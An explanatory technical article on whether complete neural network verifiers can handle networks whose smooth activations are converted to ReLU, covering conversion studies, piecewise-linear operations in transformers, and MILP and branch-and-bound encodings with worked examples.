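# Can complete verifiers handle neural networks converted to ReLU?

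## What conversion to ReLU is meant to achieve for verification

Neural network verification means proving how a trained network behaves on every input in some set. Testing covers only the inputs tried, and the set is usually infinite. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier keeps its label for a given photograph when each pixel can change by up to a small fixed amount. Complete verifiers, the most powerful tools for such tasks, either prove the claim or find an input that violates it, given enough time. Researchers developed them mainly for networks that use a simple activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), but many pretrained networks, especially transformers, use smoother functions.

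Conversion means replacing the smooth activation functions of a trained network with ReLU, then training it a little further (fine-tuning) to recover lost accuracy. The hope is that complete verifiers can handle the converted network and that it still performs the original's task. Any proof applies to the converted network, so it is useful only to someone willing to deploy that network instead of the original.

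### The activation functions

A simple network alternates two operations. An affine map multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant. An activation function then bends each result. The number that enters the activation function is the neuron's pre-activation. Without the bending, all the layers would collapse into a single affine map. Three activation functions matter here:

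- ReLU(x) = max(0, x)
- GELU(x) = x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below x
- SiLU(x) = x · σ(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)), where σ is the sigmoid function

ReLU, GELU and SiLU have similar graphs. At x = 1 they give 1, 0.84 and 0.73, at x = −1 they give 0, −0.16 and −0.27, and far from zero the differences fade. *λ-GELU* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) connects GELU to ReLU through the family x · Φ(λx), which is GELU at λ = 1 and approaches ReLU as λ grows. The method raises λ gradually during training and swaps in ReLU at the end. The paper gives verification as one reason for the swap, along with compression and interpretability, but its experiments measure accuracy and, for a language model, perplexity (how well it predicts text). Work on conversion commonly cites verification as a motive without testing a verifier.

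### What a verifier proves

Besides the network, a verification task needs an input region, the set of inputs over which the claim must hold, and a property, the claim about the outputs. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as proving that h(x) > 0 for every x in a region C, where h is a function that reduces the network's output to a single number. For the robustness of an image classifier, C contains every image whose pixels are each within ε of the original's, and h is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so the label cannot change as long as h is positive.

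Properties need not be about robustness. A well-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its network scores the possible steering commands, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes an ACAS Xu property which says, roughly, that if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own aircraft is fast, then the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. An input that meets the conditions but breaks the conclusion is a counterexample. Albarghouthi also agrees with those who think that finding the right property is harder than proving it. A verifier can report success on a property that was the wrong one to check.

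A verifier is sound if its answers are never wrong, and complete if it also always reaches an answer. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines completeness as termination on every query. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) instead calls a method complete if a counterexample must exist whenever the method fails to verify a point. For a sound tool, the two definitions are nearly equivalent. An incomplete verifier also gives trustworthy proofs, but it may return "unknown", and running it longer may not help. Incomplete methods need much less computation, and complete verifiers use them internally as a first attempt.

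### Why exact methods favour ReLU

ReLU is linear in each of its two cases. Albarghouthi writes a neuron with pre-activation h and output z as two rules: if h > 0 then z = h, and if h ≤ 0 then z = 0. These rules describe the neuron exactly. The rules for all neurons, together with the affine maps, the input region and the negation of the property, form one system of constraints. A solver either finds values that satisfy the system, including an input that is a counterexample, or proves the property by showing that no such values exist.

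The search is also guaranteed to end. Once every neuron's case is fixed, the network is an affine function of its input, and checking a linear property on that piece is a linear program, a routine optimization problem. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2^n combinations of cases, so a finite, though possibly enormous, number of splits settles any property that linear constraints can express.

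*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an early exact solver based on this structure and used it to prove properties of an ACAS Xu prototype. The solver extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLU. It tries to repair neurons whose rules the current candidate solution violates, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when the repair is difficult. Most current tools use a related scheme called branch-and-bound. The verifier computes bounds on the output, and if these do not settle the property, it splits a neuron, computes bounds for each case separately and continues.

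Smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU are not exactly linear on any interval, so splitting a neuron's input range never produces linear pieces. Shi and colleagues point out that a ReLU split at zero is linear on both sides, while for other functions it is not even obvious where to split. A verifier therefore has to enclose the curve between simpler bounds and reason about the enclosure. In Albarghouthi's example, which encloses the sigmoid in boxes, the encoding allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73 for any input between 0 and 1. This method is sound, because a property that holds for everything in the boxes also holds for the real network. It is not complete, because an apparent counterexample may rely on an output that the real sigmoid never produces at that input.

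### A network with three neurons

A small example makes this concrete. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and three neurons. Over this region both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range from −2 to 2, which gives the following ranges:

| Pre-activation | Range | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| h1 = x1 + x2 + 3 | [1, 5] | stable, output always h1 |
| h2 = x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | unstable |
| h3 = x1 + x2 − 3 | [−5, −1] | stable, output always 0 |

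A ReLU neuron is stable if its pre-activation keeps one sign over the whole input region, and unstable otherwise. Three neurons can have up to eight combinations of active and inactive states, but here only h2 is unstable, so there are two. If the network's output is a weighted sum of the three neurons with weights a1, a2 and a3, it equals a1(x1 + x2 + 3) + a2(x1 − x2) where x1 ≥ x2, and a1(x1 + x2 + 3) where x1 < x2. The weight a3 does not appear because h3 is zero over the whole region. The output is linear in each case, so two linear programs can decide any linear property of this network.

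With GELU in the same places, none of the three neurons simplifies. The third, which outputs zero under ReLU, now outputs about −0.16 when h3 = −1 and about −0.0000014 when h3 = −5, and follows a curve in between. The first nearly copies its input, but never exactly. A verifier has to enclose all three curves, and splitting them never removes the curvature, however many times it is done. The first benefit of conversion for an exact method is that some neurons can be eliminated from the problem.

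Whether a neuron is stable depends on the input region as well as the weights. If both inputs range over [−2, 2], then h1 covers [−1, 7], h3 covers [−7, 1], and all three neurons are unstable. If the inputs instead stay within 0.1 of (0.5, −0.5) in each coordinate, then h2 stays between 0.8 and 1.2, every neuron is stable, and the network is a single affine function on that region.

Verifiers must first compute these ranges, which they do by bound propagation, working out lower and upper limits layer by layer from the limits of the input region. This gives the exact ranges in the first layer of the example, but may give wider ranges in deeper layers. Let z1 and z2 be the ReLU outputs of the first two neurons, and let a second-layer neuron have pre-activation z2 − z1 + 0.5. Since z1 lies in [1, 5] and z2 in [0, 2], the simplest calculation gives [−4.5, 1.5], which straddles zero. The true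 range is [−4.5, −0.5], because z1 and z2 depend on the same inputs and z2 cannot be 2 when z1 is 1. The neuron is stable, but a verifier with only the simple bounds must treat it as unstable. In practice, "unstable" therefore means that the computed bounds straddle zero, and the number of unstable neurons depends partly on how tight those bounds are.

### Verifiable in principle, verifiable in time

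Whether an exact procedure exists for a network is a separate question from whether a verifier finishes in a reasonable time, though people often conflate the two. Conversion to ReLU affects them very differently.

Verifying a network made only of affine maps and ReLU is NP-complete, so an exact procedure exists, though no known one avoids exponential time in the worst case. For networks with sigmoid and tanh activations, the existence of such a procedure depends on a problem posed by Alfred Tarski. He asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Isac and colleagues proved that the two problems are equivalent, and Tarski's was still open when they wrote, some seventy years after he posed it. Their theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, but does not directly cover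 GELU or SiLU. Because SiLU uses only exponentials and ordinary arithmetic, a positive answer to Tarski's question would make SiLU networks decidable as well. GELU depends on an integral of the bell curve and needs a separate argument.

This advantage is real but small. Isac and colleagues also report that if any fixed error ε is allowed in the output range, the problem is NP-complete for both smooth and piecewise-linear activations, provided their slopes are bounded, as those of GELU and SiLU are. The theoretical difference therefore concerns properties that hold or fail by a very small margin, and it matters little to an engineer who can accept a small safety margin. Conversion does not always provide even this advantage, since replacing a transformer's activation functions leaves its attention and normalization steps nonlinear.

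"Exact" also applies only to arithmetic on real numbers, while networks run in floating point, with rounding at every step. Li and colleagues cite work showing that rounding errors can cause some complete verifiers to produce false proofs. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, now guards against part of this problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the organisers rerun every reported counterexample in one fixed software environment, but concede that borderline cases can still change with execution details.

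A complete verifier guarantees an eventual answer, but getting that answer in a reasonable time is harder. The number of cases may grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, as *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) explains, so the guarantee can be of very little use. For example, the ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, which is tiny by current standards. They were originally verified with a complete method, but according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

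The competition's time limits offer a usable standard for "in time". Each instance has one network, one property and one time limit, and the limits for a whole benchmark can total at most six hours, for example 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. In 2025 the limit was 20 seconds for a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, 100 seconds for image classifiers on the CIFAR-100 dataset, 116 seconds for ACAS Xu and up to 480 seconds for traffic-sign networks. Each tool runs on a single rented cloud machine. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. A timeout scores zero, the same as "unknown", so a complete verifier that runs out of time has no advantage over an incomplete one that gives up.

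In what follows, a network is tractable for a given kind of property if a complete verifier settles most instances within limits like these, minutes each on one machine. This standard is somewhat arbitrary. It reflects the organisers' budget more than any safety requirement, and a manufacturer certifying an aircraft component could wait a week. But where the work doubles with each additional unstable neuron, raising the limit from 116 seconds to a week allows only about twelve more of them. A longer limit would therefore not change much which networks count as tractable.

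Hardly anyone has taken a pretrained smooth network, converted it and run a complete verifier on the result. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a language model the size of GPT-2, built with LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that keeps a small slope for negative inputs, in place of GELU. The solver's proofs cover only one small, specially constructed circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark, and only on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. We therefore have to judge whether converted networks are tractable from indirect evidence: what drives a verifier's running time, which networks verifiers can already finish, and how many unstable neurons comparable models have.

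## What conversion changes in a network and what it leaves nonlinear

Most research on conversion aims to make inference faster. ReLU outputs exact zeros, and hardware can skip the multiplications that follow a zero. Papers on conversion therefore report accuracy and the share of zeros, and rarely discuss what kind of function the converted network computes. An exact verifier of the kind described above needs a piecewise-linear network, one whose input space divides into finitely many pieces with an affine function on each. Some converted networks meet this condition, but converted transformers do not, because their activation functions are only one of several sources of curvature.

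### Why replacing the function is not enough

ReLU differs little from GELU or SiLU at any single point. It exceeds GELU by t · Φ(−t) at distance t on either side of zero, a gap that peaks at about 0.17 when t is 0.75. It exceeds SiLU by t / (1 + e^t), which peaks at about 0.28 when t is 1.28.

These differences add up. ReLU is never below GELU or SiLU, so every neuron's error has the same sign, and each neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of the errors. With 1,000 incoming neurons, an error of 0.17 in each, and weights of size 0.03, the sum could reach 0.17 × 0.03 × 1,000, or about 5, if all the weights had the same sign. In practice the weights have mixed signs and most of the error cancels, but the rest passes on to every later layer. The replacement also loses some information, because ReLU outputs zero for every negative input. For moderately negative inputs, GELU and SiLU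 give small outputs that vary with the input, and later layers may have learned to use them.

Pérez-Corral and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in trained networks and changed nothing else. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier with about 11 million parameters, fell from 74% to 67% on CIFAR-100. The accuracy of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, fell from 71% to 68% on a reduced version of ImageNet. The language model GPT-2 deteriorated so badly that the researchers left it out of their results table. Converted networks need some further training to adjust their weights.

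### Replacing first and training afterwards

The most direct way to convert a network is to keep all its weights, replace the activation function with ReLU and resume training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, did this to BERT-Large, a language model with about 340 million parameters. They wanted to split the feed-forward block in each transformer layer, which applies linear maps and an activation function to each token separately, into parts that could be skipped. They continued the original pretraining task on Wikipedia and a collection of books. After 400 optimization steps, the training loss was close to the original model's, whereas pretraining itself took roughly 10,000 steps. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points on both sentiment classification and textual inference.

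*ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) applied the recipe to models with seven billion parameters, replacing GELU in Falcon and SiLU in Llama. Each model was then trained on 30 billion tokens of web text, about 3% of the trillion tokens used to train Llama. Average accuracy over nine tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2% for Falcon and from 68.4% to 67.1% for Llama. Falcon lost more than five points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but nothing on TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions.

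Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that part of the loss comes from the extra training and not from ReLU. They fine-tuned the models with other activation functions and found similar scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. This is weak evidence for Falcon, because every version scored between 26% and 28% on questions with four options, barely better than guessing. They also tried a second stage, which inserts additional ReLUs after the normalization layers and lowers scores by up to another 0.7 points on average. The added ReLUs reduce computation but would make verification harder, because the normalization stays in place and the verifier has more neurons to split.

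*Turbo Sparse* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2024) appears to report the largest published conversion, of Mistral (seven billion parameters) and Mixtral (47 billion). Both models have gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply the activated output of one linear map (the gate) by the output of another. Earlier conversions of such models applied ReLU only to the gate, while Song and colleagues applied it to both outputs. After training on 150 billion tokens, the models scored about two points higher on average across benchmarks than before conversion.

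That gain is not evidence that ReLU is better, because the new training data included mathematics and code, and a final round of instruction tuning used a set of mathematical word problems. Mistral's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 40% to 51%, while its score on the commonsense test WinoGrande fell from 79% to 76%. Song and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training two 300-million-parameter models from scratch on the same five billion tokens. Perplexity was practically the same, at 28.45 with the double ReLU and 28.48 with the usual SiLU gate.

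### Switching or hardening during training

A developer who controls the original training run can prepare the network for ReLU during that run. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and switched them to ReLU for the last 5, 10 or 20% of the training steps. The loss jumped at the switch and then recovered quickly. But when a model used only SiLU before the switch, it ended up no better than one trained with ReLU from the start.

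In the version that worked, the network randomly uses either SiLU or ReLU for negative inputs during the earlier training, so the weights have to work with both. It is then switched fully to ReLU for the last 5% of training. The average benchmark score after the switch was 45.1% for the smaller model and 50.9% for the larger. Separate models trained and run with SiLU scored 45.4% and 51.5%, and models trained with ReLU throughout scored 44.1% and 48.6%. The final phase was still essential. In one configuration of the smaller model, the validation loss with ReLU was 2.53 without the final phase and 2.14 with it.

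The plain switch's poor result here is a little surprising, because direct replacement worked for Falcon and Llama. The training budget may explain it. Five per cent of the smaller model's training is about 2.4 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what Mirzadeh and colleagues used, and the learning rate was already very low by then. The studies also differ on how much ReLU worsens performance. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports equal loss for 1.5-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with SiLU and ReLU, with slightly better task accuracy for SiLU, whereas Lomeli and colleagues found a clear disadvantage for ReLU at the same size.

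In gradual hardening, the λ-GELU method of Pérez-Corral and colleagues, λ adapts freely for the first quarter of the epochs and then rises linearly to about 160. The activation x · Φ(λx) equals GELU(λx)/λ, so its largest gap from ReLU is inversely proportional to λ and falls from 0.17 to about 0.001. Replacing it with ReLU then needs no further training. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 74% to 72%, compared with 67% without hardening, and DeiT-Tiny lost no accuracy.

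On a small tabular dataset, however, the hardened network was four points worse than the ordinary GELU network before the swap, so hardening had mostly moved the loss to an earlier stage instead of avoiding it. GPT-2 also broke at the swap despite the hardening. This may be because the experiment swaps the function at the epoch with the best validation score, when λ may still be well short of its target.

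Vision networks seem to need only a very short fine-tuning run after conversion to ReLU. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) trained three networks with GELU, then trained each with ReLU for one epoch, a single pass through the training data. The networks were a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain stack of fully connected layers), a ResNet-18 and MaxViT-Tiny, a vision transformer with about 31 million parameters. The MLP and MaxViT-Tiny did better than the same architectures trained with ReLU from scratch, by about 5 and 0.5 points respectively, while the ResNet did slightly worse. In MaxViT-Tiny, only the standard GELU activations were replaced, and the rest of the architecture was unchanged.

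| Study | Network | Training with ReLU or toward it | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-Large, sentiment | 400 steps | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-Large, inference | 400 steps | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Falcon 7B | 30 billion tokens | 66.8 | 65.2 |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Llama 7B | 30 billion tokens | 68.4 | 67.1 |
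| Song and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 150 billion tokens, new data | 61.6 | 63.7 |
| Song and colleagues | Mixtral 47B | 150 billion tokens, new data | 69.3 | 71.8 |
| Lomeli and colleagues | 1.5B language model | last 5% of training | 45.4 (separate SiLU model) | 45.1 |
| Lomeli and colleagues | 3B language model | last 5% of training | 51.5 (separate SiLU model) | 50.9 |
| Pérez-Corral and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | hardening over last 75% of epochs | 74 | 72 |
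| Shvetsov and colleagues | MLP | one epoch | 51.49 | 51.55 |
| Shvetsov and colleagues | ResNet-18 | one epoch | 94.03 | 93.05 |
| Shvetsov and colleagues | MaxViT-Tiny | one epoch | 70.30 | 70.15 |

The scores come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row. Outside the two rows with new data, no score drops by more than two points, so accuracy is not the main obstacle to conversion.

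### Which operations are piecewise linear

A network is piecewise linear if each of its operations is. Adding piecewise-linear functions, or feeding one into another, gives another piecewise-linear function. Multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, or dividing by such a quantity, generally does not.

| Operation | What it does to its input | Piecewise linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected or convolutional layer | weighted sums with fixed weights | yes |
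| ReLU, max pooling | takes the larger of several values | yes |
| Residual connection | adds a block's input to its output | yes |
| Batch normalization at inference | shifts and scales by fixed numbers | yes |
| Layer normalization, RMSNorm | divides by the size or spread of the current input | no |
| Attention scores | multiply queries by keys | no |
| Softmax | exponentials divided by their sum | no |
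| Attention output | multiplies attention weights by values | no |
| Gated feed-forward block with ReLU | multiplies two linear maps of the input | no |
| Squared ReLU | squares positive inputs | no |

Every operation in a converted MLP or ResNet is piecewise linear at inference, so both architectures are piecewise linear from input to output. This includes the ResNet's batch normalization. During training, batch normalization rescales each value by the mean and spread of the current batch of examples, which is not a linear operation. At inference it uses fixed averages collected during training, so it becomes an affine map that one can merge into the neighbouring convolution.

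Transformers use layer normalization or a simpler variant, RMSNorm, both of which compute new statistics for every input. If RMSNorm receives the two numbers 1 and t, it divides both by the root of their mean square, so the second output is t / √((1 + t²)/2). This output is almost linear near t = 0 and flattens out as t grows. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explicitly contrasts layer normalization with batch normalization. One can absorb layer normalization's centring and learned scaling into neighbouring layers, but the division has to happen at inference.

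In attention, each token's query, key and value are linear maps of its current representation, but the next three steps are nonlinear. The model multiplies queries by keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. When a single number x is both query and key, the score is x², and splitting cannot make x² linear, just as it cannot for GELU. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) identified self-attention as the hardest part of a transformer to verify, and *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) still gives softmax attention as the reason transformers lag behind feed-forward networks. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) notes that the products in attention are also difficult to encode.

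Conversion changes only the feed-forward block, and whether that block becomes piecewise linear depends on the architecture. It does in BERT-Large and Falcon, whose blocks consist of a linear map, an activation function and another linear map. Llama, Mistral and the models of Lomeli and colleagues have gated blocks. With ReLU on the gate, a gated block computes max(0, a) · b, where a and b are both linear in the block's input. This product is zero where a is negative, which helps a verifier, but it is the quadratic function a · b where a is positive. The double ReLU of Song and colleagues gives max(0, a) · max(0, b), which is zero in more places but still quadratic elsewhere.

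*Training nGPT* (2026) describes experiments with the Nemotron-3 architecture, whose feed-forward blocks use the square of ReLU. This function is quadratic for positive inputs, so despite its name, a model that uses it is not nearly ready for an exact verifier. Converting it to plain ReLU would also be a much bigger change than converting GELU. At an input of 3, squared ReLU gives 9 and ReLU gives 3, and the gap grows with the input.

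A converted transformer has fewer operations that are not piecewise linear than the original, but splitting its neurons still does not give an exact answer. This applies to MaxViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny as well as the language models.

### Removing the other nonlinear operations

One could try to convert the remaining operations in the same way, by replacing each with something simpler and fine-tuning. This works surprisingly well for normalization. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) did it first, for the smallest GPT-2 model, using 500 million tokens. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replace the standard deviation that layer normalization computes for each token with a fixed average, which makes the operation an affine map. Replacing all the normalization layers at once irreparably damages the model,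 so they replace one at a time and let the loss stabilize in between. The process took between 300 and 800 fine-tuning steps.

The altered models' losses were between 0.03 and 0.1 higher than the originals' on a filtered collection of text, where the originals' losses lie between 2.4 and 2.8. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. On the unfiltered text, the largest altered model had a mean loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original, although the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. Baroni and colleagues trace the high mean to a very small number of sequences on which the altered model is extremely overconfident. The filtering had removed sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data. An average over typical inputs can therefore hide a complete failure on the rare inputs that verification is supposed to cover.

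Attention is harder to replace. Several recent conversions target softmax because its computation grows quickly with input length, but few of them produce anything piecewise linear. *ET* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) converts two DeiT vision transformers to a form of attention that needs less computation, losing at most 0.25 points on ImageNet, but keeps exact softmax among neighbouring tokens. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026) covers conversion from softmax to linear attention, including a ReLU-based version. In this conversion, copying the old attention weights works poorly, but the new attention can learn to imitate the old, and the feed-forward weights can be copied directly. Linear attention removes the exponential but still multiplies queries, keys and values together.

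Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) show in *Are Transformers More Robust?* how those products affect an exact verifier. They built small transformers for a lane departure warning system and chose every component to suit verification. The feed-forward blocks use ReLU, and the layer normalization omits the division. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, which also produces non-negative weights that add up to one but is piecewise linear. For two scores t and 0, sparsemax gives the first a weight of 0 if t is below −1, (t + 1)/2 if t is between −1 and 1, and 1 if t is above 1.

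The resulting problem was still nonlinear. Liao and colleagues had to formulate it as a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and some constraints contain products of variables. A few of those products come from their encoding of sparsemax and might be avoided with a different one, but the products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values are part of the network itself. A transformer with ReLU, sparsemax and simplified normalization is therefore piecewise polynomial, and verifying it exactly requires different and generally slower tools than those built for ReLU networks.

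*InhibiDistilbert* (Zhang and Brannvall, 2025) eliminates the products by replacing the attention of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, with a mechanism that uses only absolute differences, addition and ReLU. The mechanism measures the distance between a query and a key by adding up the absolute differences of their coordinates. It then subtracts this distance from the values and sets negative results to zero, so that distant tokens contribute little. Each of these steps is piecewise linear. The new model learned to imitate DistilBERT layer by layer, and then as a whole. It averaged 74.5 on GLUE, a set of language tasks, against 77.0 for the original. The two models scored equally on film reviews, and the biggest loss was on judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score fell from 51 to 40.

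Zhang and Brannvall changed only the attention, so DistilBERT's GELU and layer normalization remained. Combining the three conversions would in principle give a language model that is piecewise linear throughout, though nobody seems to have published one. Such a model would suit a verifier poorly. The new attention computes one absolute value and two cut-offs for every coordinate of every pair of tokens. With 128 tokens and DistilBERT's 768 coordinates, each layer has about 38 million operations with a kink, compared with about 390,000 neurons (128 × 3,072) in its feed-forward block. Removing the products from attention would multiply the number of places where a verifier may have to split by nearly a hundred.

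### Why a proof does not carry over to the original

A property that a verifier proves for the converted network may not hold for the original, even if the two networks have nearly the same accuracy. This can happen with a single neuron. Suppose the pre-activation h ranges from −2 to −0.5, the output is the activated value plus 0.1, and the property is that the output is positive. With ReLU, the output is 0.1 over the whole range, so the property holds. With GELU, the output at h = −0.75 is about −0.07, so the property fails.

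A proof about the converted network also holds for the original if its margin exceeds a bound on the difference between the two networks. Let h_conv(x) and h_orig(x) be the quantities that must stay positive in the converted and the original network. If they differ by at most δ for every x in the input region, and the verifier proves that h_conv(x) > δ throughout that region, then h_orig(x) > 0 there too. In the example δ is 0.17, so a constant of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would have been enough.

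A useful δ is hard to find for a real network. It must bound the difference on the worst input in the region, so test accuracy, which is an average over a sample, does not provide one. The largest GPT-2 model without normalization shows how much two networks can differ on inputs that hardly affect the median, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using their altered models as stand-ins for the originals. One could start from 0.17 per neuron and carry the error forward through the weights, but such estimates grow fast. If the possible error doubles at each layer, it is about a thousand times larger after ten layers. Fine-tuning makes a bound harder to find, because the two networks no longer have the same weights and the 0.17 covers only part of the difference.

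A tighter bound would require feeding the same input to the original and converted networks and verifying the difference between their outputs. This combined problem still contains every GELU or SiLU that conversion was supposed to remove, so a verifier that could solve it could probably verify the original network directly.

Counterexamples are easier to reuse. If the verifier finds an input on which the converted network violates the property, one can run the original network on that input. If the original also violates the property, the input is a counterexample for it too, however much the two networks differ. If the original satisfies the property on that input, it may still violate it elsewhere in the region.

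## Why unstable neurons determine the cost of exact verification

A converted MLP or ResNet is piecewise linear, so a complete verifier can prove or disprove any linear property of it, given enough time. The time needed depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network, because only unstable neurons require separate cases. Some verifiers translate the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Others run their own branch-and-bound search based on fast bound propagation.

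The three-neuron network from the first section can illustrate both methods. Its inputs x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], so h1 = x1 + x2 + 3 lies in [1, 5] and h2 = x1 − x2 lies in [−2, 2]. Let the output be y = ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2), which omits the third neuron, and let the property to verify be y ≥ 0.5.

### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe an encoding that uses the bounds of each neuron. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation h lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The encoding introduces a variable z for the output and a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires:

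- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ h
- z ≤ u · a
- z ≤ h − l · (1 − a)

If a = 0, the third constraint forces z = 0, and the second then allows only h ≤ 0. The fourth has no effect, because h is never below l. If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints together give z = h, and the first then allows only h ≥ 0. The constraints therefore describe ReLU exactly, and the value of a indicates whether the neuron is active.

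A stable neuron needs no binary variable. If l ≥ 0, the encoding is z = h, and if u ≤ 0, it is z = 0. The number of binary variables therefore equals the number of unstable neurons, U. In the example, only h2 needs a binary variable, a, with the constraints z2 ≤ 2a and z2 ≤ h2 + 2(1 − a).

A MILP solver usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. In the example, the linear program's smallest y is 0, at x1 = x2 = −1 with a = 0.5 and z2 = 1. The real neuron outputs 0 at that input, so this solution is possible only because a is fractional. The solver then tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately and finds a minimum of 1 in both cases, which proves the property. A MILP solver therefore runs its own branch-and-bound search, splitting on binary variables.

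### Tightening the bounds before the solve

The bounds l and u appear in the constraints, so the verifier must compute them first. Loose bounds make some stable neurons look unstable, which adds binary variables. They also weaken the first linear program. If the only known bounds on h2 were −4 and 4, the solver's first bound on y would be −1 instead of 0.

Interval arithmetic, the calculation from the first section, is fast but ignores dependencies between neurons. Minimizing and maximizing each pre-activation with a linear program gives tighter bounds but takes much longer. Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic for every neuron and solve linear programs only for those whose pre-activation sign is still undetermined, because a tighter bound would not further simplify the encoding of a neuron already known to be stable.

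They tested these choices on a small convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier spent an average of 3.44 seconds per image on bounds and only 0.08 seconds on the MILP. They kept the network and properties the same in every run. Computing the bounds for all possible images instead of the small region around each one raised the average solving time to 56 seconds. Replacing l and u with a symmetric pair −M and M, as several earlier tools did, raised the total from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour.

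### Branch-and-bound with linear bounds

Verifiers with their own search bound the output directly instead of using a MILP solver. They enclose each unstable ReLU between straight lines, a step called relaxation. The tightest enclosure is the triangle bounded by z ≥ 0, z ≥ h and z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l). The MILP encoding gives the same triangle when a may be fractional, so both kinds of verifier start from the same approximation.

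Solving a linear program over all the triangles is slow for a large network. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses bound propagation instead. This method keeps the upper side of the triangle but replaces the two lower sides with a single line z ≥ αh, where α can be any number between 0 and 1. With one line above and one below each neuron, the verifier can work backwards from the output, replacing each layer with linear expressions in the layer before it, until it has a linear function of the inputs. These steps are mostly matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors (GPUs).

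For the running example, the calculation goes as follows.

1. With intervals alone, ReLU(h1) is at least 1 and ReLU(h2) is at most 2, so y ≥ −1. This does not settle the property.
2. With the relaxation, ReLU(h1) equals h1 exactly, and ReLU(h2) is at most 0.5 · h2 + 1. Therefore y ≥ (x1 + x2 + 3) − (0.5(x1 − x2) + 1) = 0.5 · x1 + 1.5 · x2 + 2. The smallest value over the input region is 0, which is still below 0.5.
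3. After a split on h2, the case h2 ≥ 0 gives y = 2 · x2 + 3, and the case h2 ≤ 0 gives y = x1 + x2 + 3. Both are at least 1, so the property holds.

The second-layer neuron in the first section had pre-activation z2 − z1 + 0.5, which equals 0.5 − y. The successive upper bounds on y were 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and only the last one shows that the neuron is stable. Deciding whether a deep neuron is stable is itself a verification problem, and verifiers usually compute an approximate answer because an exact one for every neuron would take too much computation.

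In a larger network, the verifier keeps a list of open subproblems and repeats these steps until it empties the list or finds a counterexample.

The choice of which neuron to split matters because a split that barely improves the bound leaves two problems almost as hard as the original. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would tighten the output bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. At h = 0, the top of the triangle lies −l · u/(u − l) above the true output. For h2 this gap is 1, which accounts for the whole difference between the relaxed bound of 0 and the true minimum of 1. An unstable neuron with bounds [−0.1, 2] would have a gap of only about 0.1, so it is usually a poor candidate for splitting.

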